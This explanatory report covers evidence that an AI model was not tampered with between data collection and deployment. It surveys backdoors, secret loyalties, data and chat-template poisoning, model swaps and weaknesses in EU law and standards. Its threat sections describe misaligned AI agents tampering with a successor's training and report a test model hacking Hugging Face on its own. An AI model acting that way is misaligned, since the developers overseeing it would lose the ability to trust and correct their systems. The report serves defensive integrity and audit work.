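# Documenting the integrity of an AI model: evidence against tampering from training to deployment

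## What model integrity means and how it is broken

An AI model has integrity when nobody has made unauthorised changes to the model, its training data or the systems that train and run it. The term comes from information security, where it is used along with confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (a system works when people need it). In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply all three to advanced AI. Stealing a model breaks confidentiality, flooding a data centre with traffic until it fails breaks availability, and planting hidden behaviour in a model breaks integrity. They think integrity has received too little attention. Companies already work to prevent outages because outages cost them money, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting models against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no comparable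 framework for tampering.

A model can be stolen without losing its integrity. An intruder who only copies the files does the developer great harm, but the original still behaves as it did before, and so does the copy until someone changes it. Integrity can also be broken without a theft. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began giving users controversial claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its code review for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dates the change to the early hours of 14 May and adds that xAI had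 explained an incident in February the same way. By xAI's account, someone had tampered with the model's instructions rather than the model itself, so the definition of model integrity has to include the systems that run a model.

### Weights, checkpoints, hashes and signatures

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights in small steps until the model predicts its training data well, and the final weights determine how it behaves. Who can change them depends on how the developer distributes the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users of a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude cannot modify its weights, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. Somebody breaches an open model's integrity by passing off a changed copy as the original. Making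 the changed copy is not a breach in itself, since the developer has invited people to do so.

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. They can resume a run from a checkpoint after a crash, and an investigator can later use the checkpoints to trace how the weights changed.

To tell whether two such files are the same, people compare their hashes, which are short values computed from the files. SHA-256, a common method, returns 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. However, an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash published next to it. A digital signature solves this problem because the developer computes it with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check who vouched for the file and that the file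 has not changed since. Sigstore, a signing framework that *Sentry* (2025) describes, ties each signature to a verified identity and enters it in a transparency log, a public record in which nobody can quietly delete or rewrite an entry.

Hashes and signatures show that a file has not changed since it was hashed or signed, but not that it was sound at that point. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest publisher of compressed versions of other people's models can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest publisher can sign a clean one.

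### What an attacker can alter at each stage

A model passes through many hands and machines before anyone uses it, and each stage offers something different to alter.

Tampering can begin during data collection. Developers gather text and code from the public web, buy or commission more, and generate some with other models. An attacker can plant material where the developer's software will collect it, change a dataset in storage, or weaken the filters that should remove bad material. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and that users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the case deserves a little caution, but it shows that an attack can start far from the developer's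 premises.

In pre-training, the model learns from the collected data on large clusters of specialised chips. The training code, settings and checkpoints can be tampered with at this stage, as well as the data. The best-known case concerns ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, which dismissed an intern in August 2024 for having "maliciously interfered" with model training. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million), alleging that he had sabotaged training by manipulating code and making unauthorised modifications, according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). These are ByteDance's allegations. Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) reports that the company also called the rumoured scale of the damage "seriously exaggerated" and said that its large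 models were unaffected.

Post-training turns the raw predictor into an assistant, using much smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. An attacker can alter the examples, the ratings or the code that scores the model's answers. Most of this material is private, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a developer trains on users' feedback, outsiders can coax bad answers out of the model and reward them with a thumbs-up.

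Many models are then compressed, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits (say 4 instead of 16) so that the model fits on smaller machines. This produces a new file with a new hash, and the original developer's signature does not apply to it. A third party often does the compressing, and users of the file then depend on someone the developer never vouched for.

At release, the files go to customers or to a public hub such as Hugging Face, where most open models circulate. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists what can go wrong there, including the replacement of a model with malware, and notes that attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses. Besides the weights, the package contains configuration files and a chat template, the text that software wraps around a user's message before the model receives it. *Conjunctive Poisoning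 in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on these additional files. Publishers often sign the weights but not the template, so an attacker can rewrite the template while the weights still pass verification. Signing the whole package, and checking all of it when the model runs, prevents the attack.

During serving, the model answers real requests. Someone with access to the servers can swap in other weights, edit the system prompt, as happened at xAI, or interfere with the monitoring software. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that if this software is itself a trained model, an attacker can poison it in the same way.

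### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. They think sabotage is easier to notice, because routine tests show a drop in performance. They also think it is unlikely for now, because states have historically sabotaged weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, and AI is not yet central enough to either, though they expect that to change.

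Subversion comes in three grades, the mildest of which is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. The slant could cause widespread harm if millions of people rely on the model, but it appears in every relevant answer, so an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions. Banerjee and Aarne add that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, which makes official judgments about bias contentious.

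A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, such as a phrase, a random string or a feature of the surroundings. One example is a coding model that writes sound code for everyone except the US government. When the context shows that a project belongs to the US government, the model inserts subtle vulnerabilities. Ordinary testing is likely to miss this because testers would have to trigger the condition by chance.

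The most serious breach of model integrity is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts it with overt loyalties, such as directives that a developer writes into a public specification, which customers, journalists and regulators can at least argue about. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds two scales. The first is how readily the loyalty activates, from a response to a single password to a constant watch for opportunities. The second is how much latitude the model has once the loyalty is active, from one fixed action to whatever it judges best for its principal, the party it secretly serves.

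Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for the far end of both scales, models that scheme on someone's behalf without any trigger, and they believe current models lack the intelligence and agency to do this. Narrower versions already exist. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour a principal under specific conditions, and auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to detect this. There is no sharp line between such a model and a backdoored one. Banerjee and Aarne say the difference is mainly in how capable the model is, and that the method of attack may be identical. A poisoning technique that produces a crude trigger today could therefore produce something much worse in a more capable model.

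### Attackers and their routes

They name four kinds of attacker:

- **Nation-states** have money, skilled teams and unpublished software vulnerabilities, and Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely to attack. The risk of exposure and retaliation holds them back.
- **Insiders** have legitimate access and know where the monitoring is weak. Some work for a foreign state, others act from conviction or a grudge. Prosecution deters them to a degree, so the report rates them moderately likely.
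- **Misaligned AI agents** are systems whose goals have come apart from their developers' intentions. Since AI companies use their own models to write code and do research, such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor.
- **Terrorist organisations** might well try, but with small budgets and modest skills they would mostly have to rely on crude poisoning of public data.

Financially motivated criminals are missing from the list on purpose, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

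The ranking is open to dispute. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks company leadership level with states at the top, because senior executives can access the training systems, can bypass security requirements, and will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. Banerjee and Aarne also note that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, but they rate insiders as a group below states. They judged that AI agents of the time probably lacked the ability to carry out an integrity attack. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack*, 2026). Breaking into a company differs from corrupting a successor model's training, but it requires some of the same skills.

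Banerjee and Aarne put data poisoning first among the routes open to these attackers because of the access it requires and the difficulty of detecting it. An attacker can poison public pre-training data without any access to the company, and a few hundred documents may be enough, but the attacker cannot control whether they survive filtering or have the intended effect. Poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. The company may also vet this data less strictly. In both cases, the effect of the poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious mark in the finished weights.

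Clumsy direct edits, by contrast, leave traces. Weights set to zero are conspicuous, and adding random noise raises the model's error rate sharply above the figures that developers log with each checkpoint. Careful edits can be harder to detect. Liu and Tsai changed selected numbers in a compressed model's embedding, the table that converts words into numbers, and their statistical test for tampering missed the change. Comparing the model's hash with that of a trusted copy does catch such edits. Signatures therefore justify the ranking better than visible traces do, because an edit made after signing breaks the signature, whereas a developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the resulting model.

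The exception is a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the approved one with it. The replacement can perform normally, with no stray zeros or jump in error, so Banerjee and Aarne rank swaps as a serious concern and recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at every stage.

### Why software methods carry over only in part

Much of what software companies have learned over decades about protecting code applies directly to the code, prompts and configuration files around a model. The weights are harder to protect because a reviewer can't work out the purpose of a changed weight by reading it, as they could with a changed line of code. Training changes a great many weights between successive checkpoints, and comparing the two doesn't reveal whether one bad example contributed to the changes. Weights are also harder to repair than code. Banerjee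 and Aarne note that it is difficult to trace a bias back to particular examples among trillions of words, or to remove it without making the model worse.

Software also has reproducible builds. Two people compile the same source code separately, and if they get identical files, nobody has inserted anything during compilation. Liu and Tsai report that this works for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. None of the 198 heavily downloaded repositories of compressed models they examined on Hugging Face recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression with certainty. Much of the problem is poor record-keeping. When they supplied two missing settings for four of the repositories, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly.

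Repeating a whole training run exactly is much harder because of rounding. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and adding 0.004 again has the same result. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The resulting differences are tiny at first but grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, does not solve the problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes post-training runs that had the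 same starting model and seed but ended with different weights. A repeated run's failure to match the original is therefore not evidence of tampering.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the US Software Engineering Institute's view that careful control of seeds and parallel processing reduces the difficulty of repeating a training run exactly to a set of known engineering problems. That holds for one kind of machine and one version of the software, but generally fails across different chips or versions. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) forced every sum into a fixed order, so that anyone can repeat any step of their training run on different makes of hardware and get the same bits. Their model has 1.6 billion weights, compared with hundreds of billions or more in the leading systems. The method made training about five times as expensive, and few developers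 have yet had reason to pay that much for exact repetition.

### Accidents and authorised changes

A hash check can reveal that a file has changed, but finding the cause takes further investigation. A failing disk or an interrupted copy can alter the file, and so can an attacker. Differences in behaviour are even weaker evidence of tampering, because the same open-weight model can perform differently from one hosting company to the next. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) attributes this to ordinary differences in templates, compression and serving software, along with rounding. But if a verifier tolerates such differences, an attacker could hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of a compressed model's weights could pass for rounding, and more if the verifier has to allow for a wider range of machines.

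Other changes are deliberate and within the developer's rights. Donaghy and colleagues complain that companies can downgrade the models they serve to paying subscribers. Customers may have good reason to object, but if the company approved the change through its own procedures, the model's integrity is intact. Unintended behaviour does not breach integrity either. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and xAI said that this had emerged from the model's knowledge of who made it. If so, the model had a defect, but nobody had tampered with it. If someone at the company had secretly trained it to consult Musk's views, that training would have been a breach, even if the answers were the same.

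In that last case, the person giving the secret order might be the chief executive, so it matters whose authority counts. Banerjee and Aarne's definition covers secret modifications as well as unauthorised ones, and "without authority" must cover both too if it is to apply to executives. Here, a change is authorised only if it goes through the developer's recorded approval process, and an order that bypasses that process is tampering, however senior the person who gives it.

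## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

The claim "nobody has tampered with this model" is hard to test because it doesn't specify which files make up the model or what period it covers, and no amount of records can rule out every conceivable attack. A developer can instead claim that every change to a listed set of files between two dates matches an entry in the approval record, and that the files now in use match the last approved versions. An auditor could refute this claim by finding a single file with the wrong hash or a single change without a matching approval.

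Imagine a company that trains an assistant called Larch in three stages: pre-training on web text and code, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which Larch writes answers and the training software rewards the ones that human raters or scoring programs prefer. The company then issues two compressed releases. Its own engineers make an 8-bit version, which runs on rented cloud servers and answers customers' requests. A contractor makes a 4-bit version, which anybody can download. The company does not publish the uncompressed weights. Its claim might read as follows:

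> Between 1 March 2026, when we began collecting Larch's training data, and 30 September 2026, nobody changed the files on the attached list except through our recorded approval process. We produced both releases from the approved final checkpoint using the recorded steps. This claim covers attacks by outsiders and by any one employee, executive, contractor or AI agent acting alone. We assume that the public data was sound when we collected it, that the chips and the cloud provider's software worked as documented, and that nobody else obtained our signing keys.

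### Dates, attackers and assumptions

If the period began on release day, the claim would be only that the files had not changed since the company signed them. The dishonest publisher that Liu and Tsai describe could truthfully make that claim about a backdoored file. Starting the period at data collection extends the claim to all of training, but the company must then have kept records from the first day, because it cannot reconstruct them later.

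The end date matters mostly for the hosted version. The downloadable file never changes, so anyone can compare its hash with the listed one years later. The company will keep updating its hosted service, and the claim about that service lapses on 30 September unless someone renews it. ETSI (2026), a European standards body, says it wrote its specification TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous assessment, because audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that developers keep updating and retraining.

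Which records count as evidence depends on which attackers the claim covers. A log that an administrator can edit is useful against an outsider without administrator access, but worthless against the administrator. Since Larch's claim covers any one employee, the company needs logs that no single employee can alter, so in practice somebody else must hold a copy. If one copy of an AI model writes a change to the training code and another copy approves it, a hidden loyalty in that model defeats both steps, so the company should treat the two copies as one person. The claim doesn't cover two administrators working together, so a customer who worries about that should ask for a broader one.

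The reader has to take every assumption on trust. The largest is the one about public data, because it excludes poisoning of the public web from the claim, and Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning first among the routes open to attackers. The company can't certify trillions of words, but it can narrow the assumption by promising that every document came from a recorded source on a recorded date and passed a named filter. If someone later discovers a poisoned page, the company can then look up whether Larch was trained on it.

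The claim should also state what it does not cover. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to document the parts of a model that their security practices do not cover.

### Prompts, tokenizers, adapters and safety classifiers

Several smaller components sit between users and the weights, and an attacker can use any of them to change the answers.

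The system prompt is the hardest of these to decide on because companies edit it so often. If Larch's claim excludes the prompt, the claim could be true even on a day when something like the Grok incident of May 2025 happened. Including the prompt means that every edit, even an urgent one, needs an approval and a new entry in the record. The company can keep this manageable by claiming that each prompt in use was on its approved list at the time. Instructions that business customers add for their own products fall outside the claim, since the company neither writes nor approves them.

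A tokenizer is the file that splits text into pieces, gives each piece the number that the model reads, and turns the model's output back into text. If "approve" is number 4021 and "reject" is number 977, an attacker could swap the two entries. When Larch then outputs 4021 to approve a loan application, the bank's clerk would read "reject". The tokenizer is small and almost never changes after training, so including it in the claim takes very little work, and readers should be suspicious of a claim that leaves it out.

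Adapters are small sets of extra weights that software adds to a model to specialise it, for example for legal work. The main file's hash is the same whichever adapter is loaded, so checking only that file would miss a malicious adapter. If the company makes the adapters, the list needs a line for each one that gives the version of Larch it belongs to. If customers can upload their own, the company can't vouch for what they contain. It can still record which adapter was active for each request, and the claim should cover that record, because otherwise an attacker could attach an adapter to a customer's service without leaving a trace.

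Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Covering them fully would mean documenting each classifier's training data, code and checkpoints as thoroughly as Larch's own. If the claim left them out, an attacker could switch off the screening without making the claim false. A reasonable compromise is to cover each classifier's files and settings from the day the company approves them, and to state that the claim does not cover how the classifier was trained and so does not rule out poisoning during training.

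A developer may prefer to make separate claims about the model files and the service, since the evidence for them differs and one claim may fail without the other. A developer that has proved only the narrower claim should not advertise the broader one.

### An evidence table for Larch

The table below lists the records the company would need to support the whole claim, and that an auditor should expect to see. It does not grade any actual records.

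| Part of Larch | Way in for an attacker | Control | Record the control leaves | Check on that record | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Poisoned web pages; edits to the stored dataset | Screening before use; storage that staff cannot overwrite | Source, date and hash of each document; filter results | Recompute the hashes; trace a sample to its sources | Poison that passes the filters |
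| Pre-training run | Altered code, settings or checkpoints | Two-person approval; signed checkpoints | Approval log; hash of the code that ran; signatures | Match every run and checkpoint to an approval; repeat a short stretch of training | Collusion; changes small enough to pass for rounding |
| Fine-tuning | Malicious example answers from an insider or supplier | Second reviewer for each batch | Author, reviewer and hash of each batch | Compare the batches used with those approved; review a sample again | Examples that look harmless one at a time |
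| Reinforcement learning | Dishonest ratings; altered scoring code | Several raters per answer; approval of scoring code | Ratings by rater; code version at each step | Look for unusual raters; rescore stored answers | Coordinated raters; a scoring rule with a hidden exception |
| Final checkpoint | Model swap | Signature at the end of training; verification before every later step | Signature and its entry in a transparency log | Compare the signed hash with the last training record | A stolen key; a swap before signing |
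| 8-bit hosted release | Changes during compression; a swap on the servers | Fixed compression procedure; servers that load only signed files | Settings; hashes before and after; remote attestation | Repeat the compression; verify the attestation | Flaws in the hardware or software behind the attestation |
| 4-bit download | A backdoor from the contractor; an altered copy on a public hub | Company repeats the compression before signing | Settings; hashes; company's signature | Verify the public copy; inspect the record of the repeat | Harmful behaviour that only the compressed version shows |
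| Prompt, tokenizer, adapters, classifiers | An edit on live servers | Approval of each change; regular comparison with approved versions | Change log; hashes of the active files | Compare the log with the servers' own records | Edits made and reversed between comparisons |

Doubts about one row of the table carry over to the rows below it. If poisoned documents got through the filters in March, they affected the final checkpoint and both releases, even though every later signature and hash is correct. An auditor who examines only the last three rows could find no problems and still not know whether the most likely attack had happened.

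The two releases also give outsiders different things to check. Anyone can hash the 4-bit file, but outsiders cannot repeat the contractor's work because they do not have the uncompressed weights the contractor started from, so they have to rely on the company's own repeat of it. With the hosted version, outsiders do not have even the file and must rely entirely on what the servers can prove about themselves.

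### Whether a control exists, operated and worked

A company can fill in every cell of that table truthfully and still have weak evidence, because a control may exist on paper but not in practice. For the two-person rule for training code, a written policy and the code repository's settings show that the rule exists. To show that the rule was followed, the company needs the complete list of changes from March to September, with two approvals for each, and the hashes of the code that ran, so that an auditor can look for code that never went through the repository. To show that the rule worked, the company needs to have a tester with an ordinary employee's access try to get an unapproved change into a training run, and record whether the attempt failed.

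The change to Grok's prompt bypassed a review process that, for all outsiders know, was applied to every other change that month. Even a full set of approval records for those other changes would not have shown that the process could be bypassed.

Financial auditors have long distinguished between a control's design and its operation. In the widely used SOC 2 reports on service companies, a Type 1 report examines the design of controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests their operation over a period, often several months. A customer learns very little from a Type 1 report about what happened during a seven-month training run.

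The value of a clean result depends on how often the check would have caught real tampering. If an auditor starts with a probability *q* that someone tampered, and a check catches tampering with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, then the probability of tampering after a clean result is *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*). When *q* is 5%, a check that catches half of all tampering lowers the probability to 2.6%, and one that catches 95% lowers it to 0.3%. A developer who reports a clean result without estimating *d* leaves out the most important number. Testers can estimate *d* by, for example, hiding a hundred known poisoned documents in the data and counting how many the filters remove, though the estimate holds only for the kinds of poison they thought of.

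### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts security duties on two groups of developers. Articles 11, 12 and 15 cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment, policing and medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Larch might fall under Article 55, and a firm that built a hiring tool on it would have to comply with Articles 11, 12 and 15.

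Article 11 is the closest the Act comes to requiring proof. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, requires technical documentation that will "demonstrate" compliance and give authorities what they need to assess it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Several items would help someone investigating tampering: the provenance of the training data (point 2(d)), any use of pre-trained systems from third parties (2(a)), and the changes made over the system's lifetime (6). Point 2(g) requires test logs, as well as test reports that are dated and signed by the person responsible. Point 2(h), on security, reads in full "cybersecurity measures put in place". A provider could answer it by describing its controls, which is evidence only that they exist. To find out whether the controls worked, an authority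 has to rely on point 2(g), because its tests also cover the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including security.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. These logs provide evidence only about the operation of the finished system. The article does not require a log of the training run, or protection against editing by the company that keeps the logs.

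Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* covers deliberate attacks. High-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Providers must also have controls, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which the Act defines as manipulating pre-trained components used in training. The phrase "third parties" may not cover insiders, since an executive who orders a secret change is not obviously a third party, but the sentence on poisoning does not restrict who the attacker is. Paragraph 4, on errors and faults, covers accidental corruption. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that machine-learning researchers apply "robustness" to problems with both accidental and hostile causes, so a provider's robustness tests may or may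 not cover attacks.

The research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS has turned the article into a list of actions that demonstrate compliance. One yes-or-no item in its *Article 15* is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A "yes" shows that someone ran the tests, but a reader must read the reports to learn whether the system passed.

None of these three articles applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the articles were due to apply. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers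 and deployers of such systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament and Council also added a rule in Article 42(3) that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products.

The rules for general-purpose models, including Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025, as the law firm CMS notes. Paragraph 1(d), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it lists no records they must keep. The explanation in the European Commission's *Recital 115* is mostly about preventing the model from getting out through leaks, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access or theft. It also mentions cyberattacks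 in general and securing data sets, but not somebody altering the weights.

Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard appears. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that the security measures a signatory needs depend on its "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers the measures should stop. Larch's company made the same choice in its claim, and a reader of any signatory's documents should look for it first. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the code's security aims much as the recital does, covering unauthorised release, access and theft, and also includes insider risk. The code's security appendix goes somewhat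 further on integrity. It addresses sabotage by models themselves, lists checks of training data for signs of tampering, and calls for assurance that the measures meet the goal, for example through independent reviews. The safety chapter applies to models rather than whole systems, but signatories have to consider the surrounding software when they assess risk, so they can't entirely ignore prompts and classifiers.

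### What voluntary standards ask for

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) contains the most specific list of records. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw anything that conflicts with it. The standard remains voluntary. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference is important for integrity.

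| Provision | What the standard asks for | Force | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-2 | Tools to track, authenticate and version-control AI assets | Shall | A control |
| 5.1.2-3 | An audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | Shall | A record |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Published hashes of components that others receive | Shall | A record that outsiders can check |
| 5.2.4-2 | An account of where public training data came from and how the developer used it | Shall | A record |
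| 5.2.4-2.1 | The source of the data, such as a page's address, and the date and time of collection | Should | A record precise enough to trace poison |
| 5.2.4-3 | A log of changes to system prompts and configuration | Should | A record |
| 5.2.5-1 | Security testing before release | Shall | A test of controls |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Independent testers | Should | A more credible test |
| 5.4.2-1 | Logs of system and user actions | Shall | A record |
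| 5.4.2-2 | Analysis of those logs for anomalies and breaches | Should | A check on the record |

A company can therefore conform even if nobody reads its logs. It can also conform without a separate log of prompt edits, although its general audit trail must cover prompts in some form. The requirement to publish hashes would apply to Larch's 4-bit download but not to the hosted version, whose files customers never receive. The standard describes these hashes as a way to verify authenticity but does not require the signature that would protect them from replacement.

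ETSI's reason for the rule on public data is that developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, "if at all". The records therefore have to outlast the training run, and a developer that deletes them at release loses its means of investigating.

The standard refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Until assessors share a method, two companies can claim conformance on very different evidence.

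NIST's guide SP 800-218A (July 2024) extends the agency's general framework for secure software to AI models. Booth and colleagues recommend that secure storage include model weights, pipelines and reward models (the models that score answers in reinforcement learning). Task PS.1.3 covers protecting weights from unauthorised modification, and practice PW.3 covers confirming the integrity of training data before using it. The guide covers data sourcing, training and evaluation, but not deployment and operation, so the last row of Larch's table would need another source. It is expressly "not a checklist", and a company that has adopted it may have adopted only the parts it judged relevant. A buyer who wants proof can agree by contract with the producers which of them is responsible for each practice and how each will attest to having done it.

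In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems, and in December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The overlays could matter more for evidence, because SP 800-53 has a companion volume on how to examine and test each control, while the Cybersecurity Framework by itself describes outcomes but not how to verify them.

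For training data, the closest match to Larch's table is *AI Data Security*, which the US agencies CISA, NSA and the FBI published in May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends using hashes to detect changes in stored data, digital signatures on each revision, and a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed. An auditor can check all three without relying on the developer's description. The agencies also suggest that buyers ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate is limited because a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

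## Recording and screening the training data

The company that trains Larch starts collecting data on 1 March, so its evidence has to start that day too. The central record is a dataset manifest, a list with an entry for every document the company collects. Some entries might look like this:

| Source | Collected | Licence | Hash of contents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page on a gardening forum, with its full address | 4 March 2026, 02:17 | None stated | 9f3c… | Passed all filters; in training file 1,204 |
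| File in a public code repository, with address and version | 5 March 2026, 11:40 | MIT | 41b0… | Passed all filters; in training file 3,310 |
| Product review, with its full address | 5 March 2026, 11:52 | None stated | d27e… | Removed by spam filter, version 3.2 |

Licences matter mainly for copyright, but they often name the owner of the material, which gives an investigator somebody to contact.

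An address without a hash is weak evidence, because whoever controls a web page can change it after the company has looked at it. Some public datasets, such as LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, consist only of addresses, and every user downloads the contents separately. According to a figure relayed in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60 by changing images between the original check and a later download. If the list gave a hash for each image, users could reject any that had changed, though they would also lose images that had changed for innocent reasons.

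### From collection to the training run

The company hashes each document as it arrives, before any other software touches it, and stores it where staff can't overwrite it. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in separate places and re-hashing them regularly. If a hash no longer matches, the company can restore the document from another copy.

Filters then remove spam, duplicates and other unwanted material. For each filter, the company logs the version, the settings, a hash of the code, the number of documents that went in and came out, and the hash of every document it removed. If the company collected 1.4 billion documents and removed 400 million, exactly one billion should remain. Even one extra document means that something entered by another route. The company should also keep the removed documents, because they may contain traces of an attack.

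Some programs rewrite documents instead of removing them, for example by stripping menus and adverts from a web page. The rewritten text has a new hash, so the log must link it to the original. If someone later finds poison in the dataset, these links help show which step introduced it.

Next, the company packs the billion documents into, say, 10,000 large files called shards, and combines all the hashes into one value for the whole dataset. It signs this value and enters it in a transparency log before training begins. This commits the company to the dataset, because adding or dropping a document would change the value. If it waited until after training, it could leave anything it wanted to hide out of the manifest. If the company adds data during a run, it needs to make a new commitment before the training job reads that data.

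While the job runs, the training software hashes each shard it reads and logs the result, and an auditor can compare this log with the approved manifest. A shard that the job read but nobody approved is the most obvious sign of tampering. If the job never read an approved shard, it might have crashed, or somebody might have tried to withhold material from the model. The auditor should also count how often the job read each shard, because repeated data has more influence on the model. The comparison is reliable only if nobody has falsified the log, and proving that the recorded data produced the model takes further work.

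*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, gives two benefits of recording all training data in a way that resists tampering. An attacker can't add documents unnoticed, and the company's auditors can search everything the model learned from. Without such a record, auditors can examine only the finished model, which Forethought expects to be inadequate in the long run. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies did not yet track their data this way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive, central records of all the company's critical development work, partly to ensure that nobody has manipulated training.

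### Hash trees

The simplest way to get one value for a dataset is to hash it as a single file, but then checking one document requires reading the whole dataset. Hashing a list of the documents' hashes avoids this, but an auditor still needs the whole list, which takes up 32 gigabytes for a billion documents. With a hash tree, or Merkle tree, the auditor needs less than a kilobyte of hashes to check one of those documents.

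For a dataset of eight documents, A to H, the company hashes each one, then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same for C and D, E and F, and G and H. It pairs and hashes the four resulting values to get two, ABCD and EFGH, then pairs and hashes those to get a single value called the root, which it signs and publishes.

To prove that C was in the dataset, the company gives the auditor C and the hashes of D, AB and EFGH. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's hash to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the final hash matches the published root, C was in the dataset in exactly this form. The company can't cheat by supplying an altered C with made-up hashes, because nobody knows a practical way to find inputs that lead to a given SHA-256 value.

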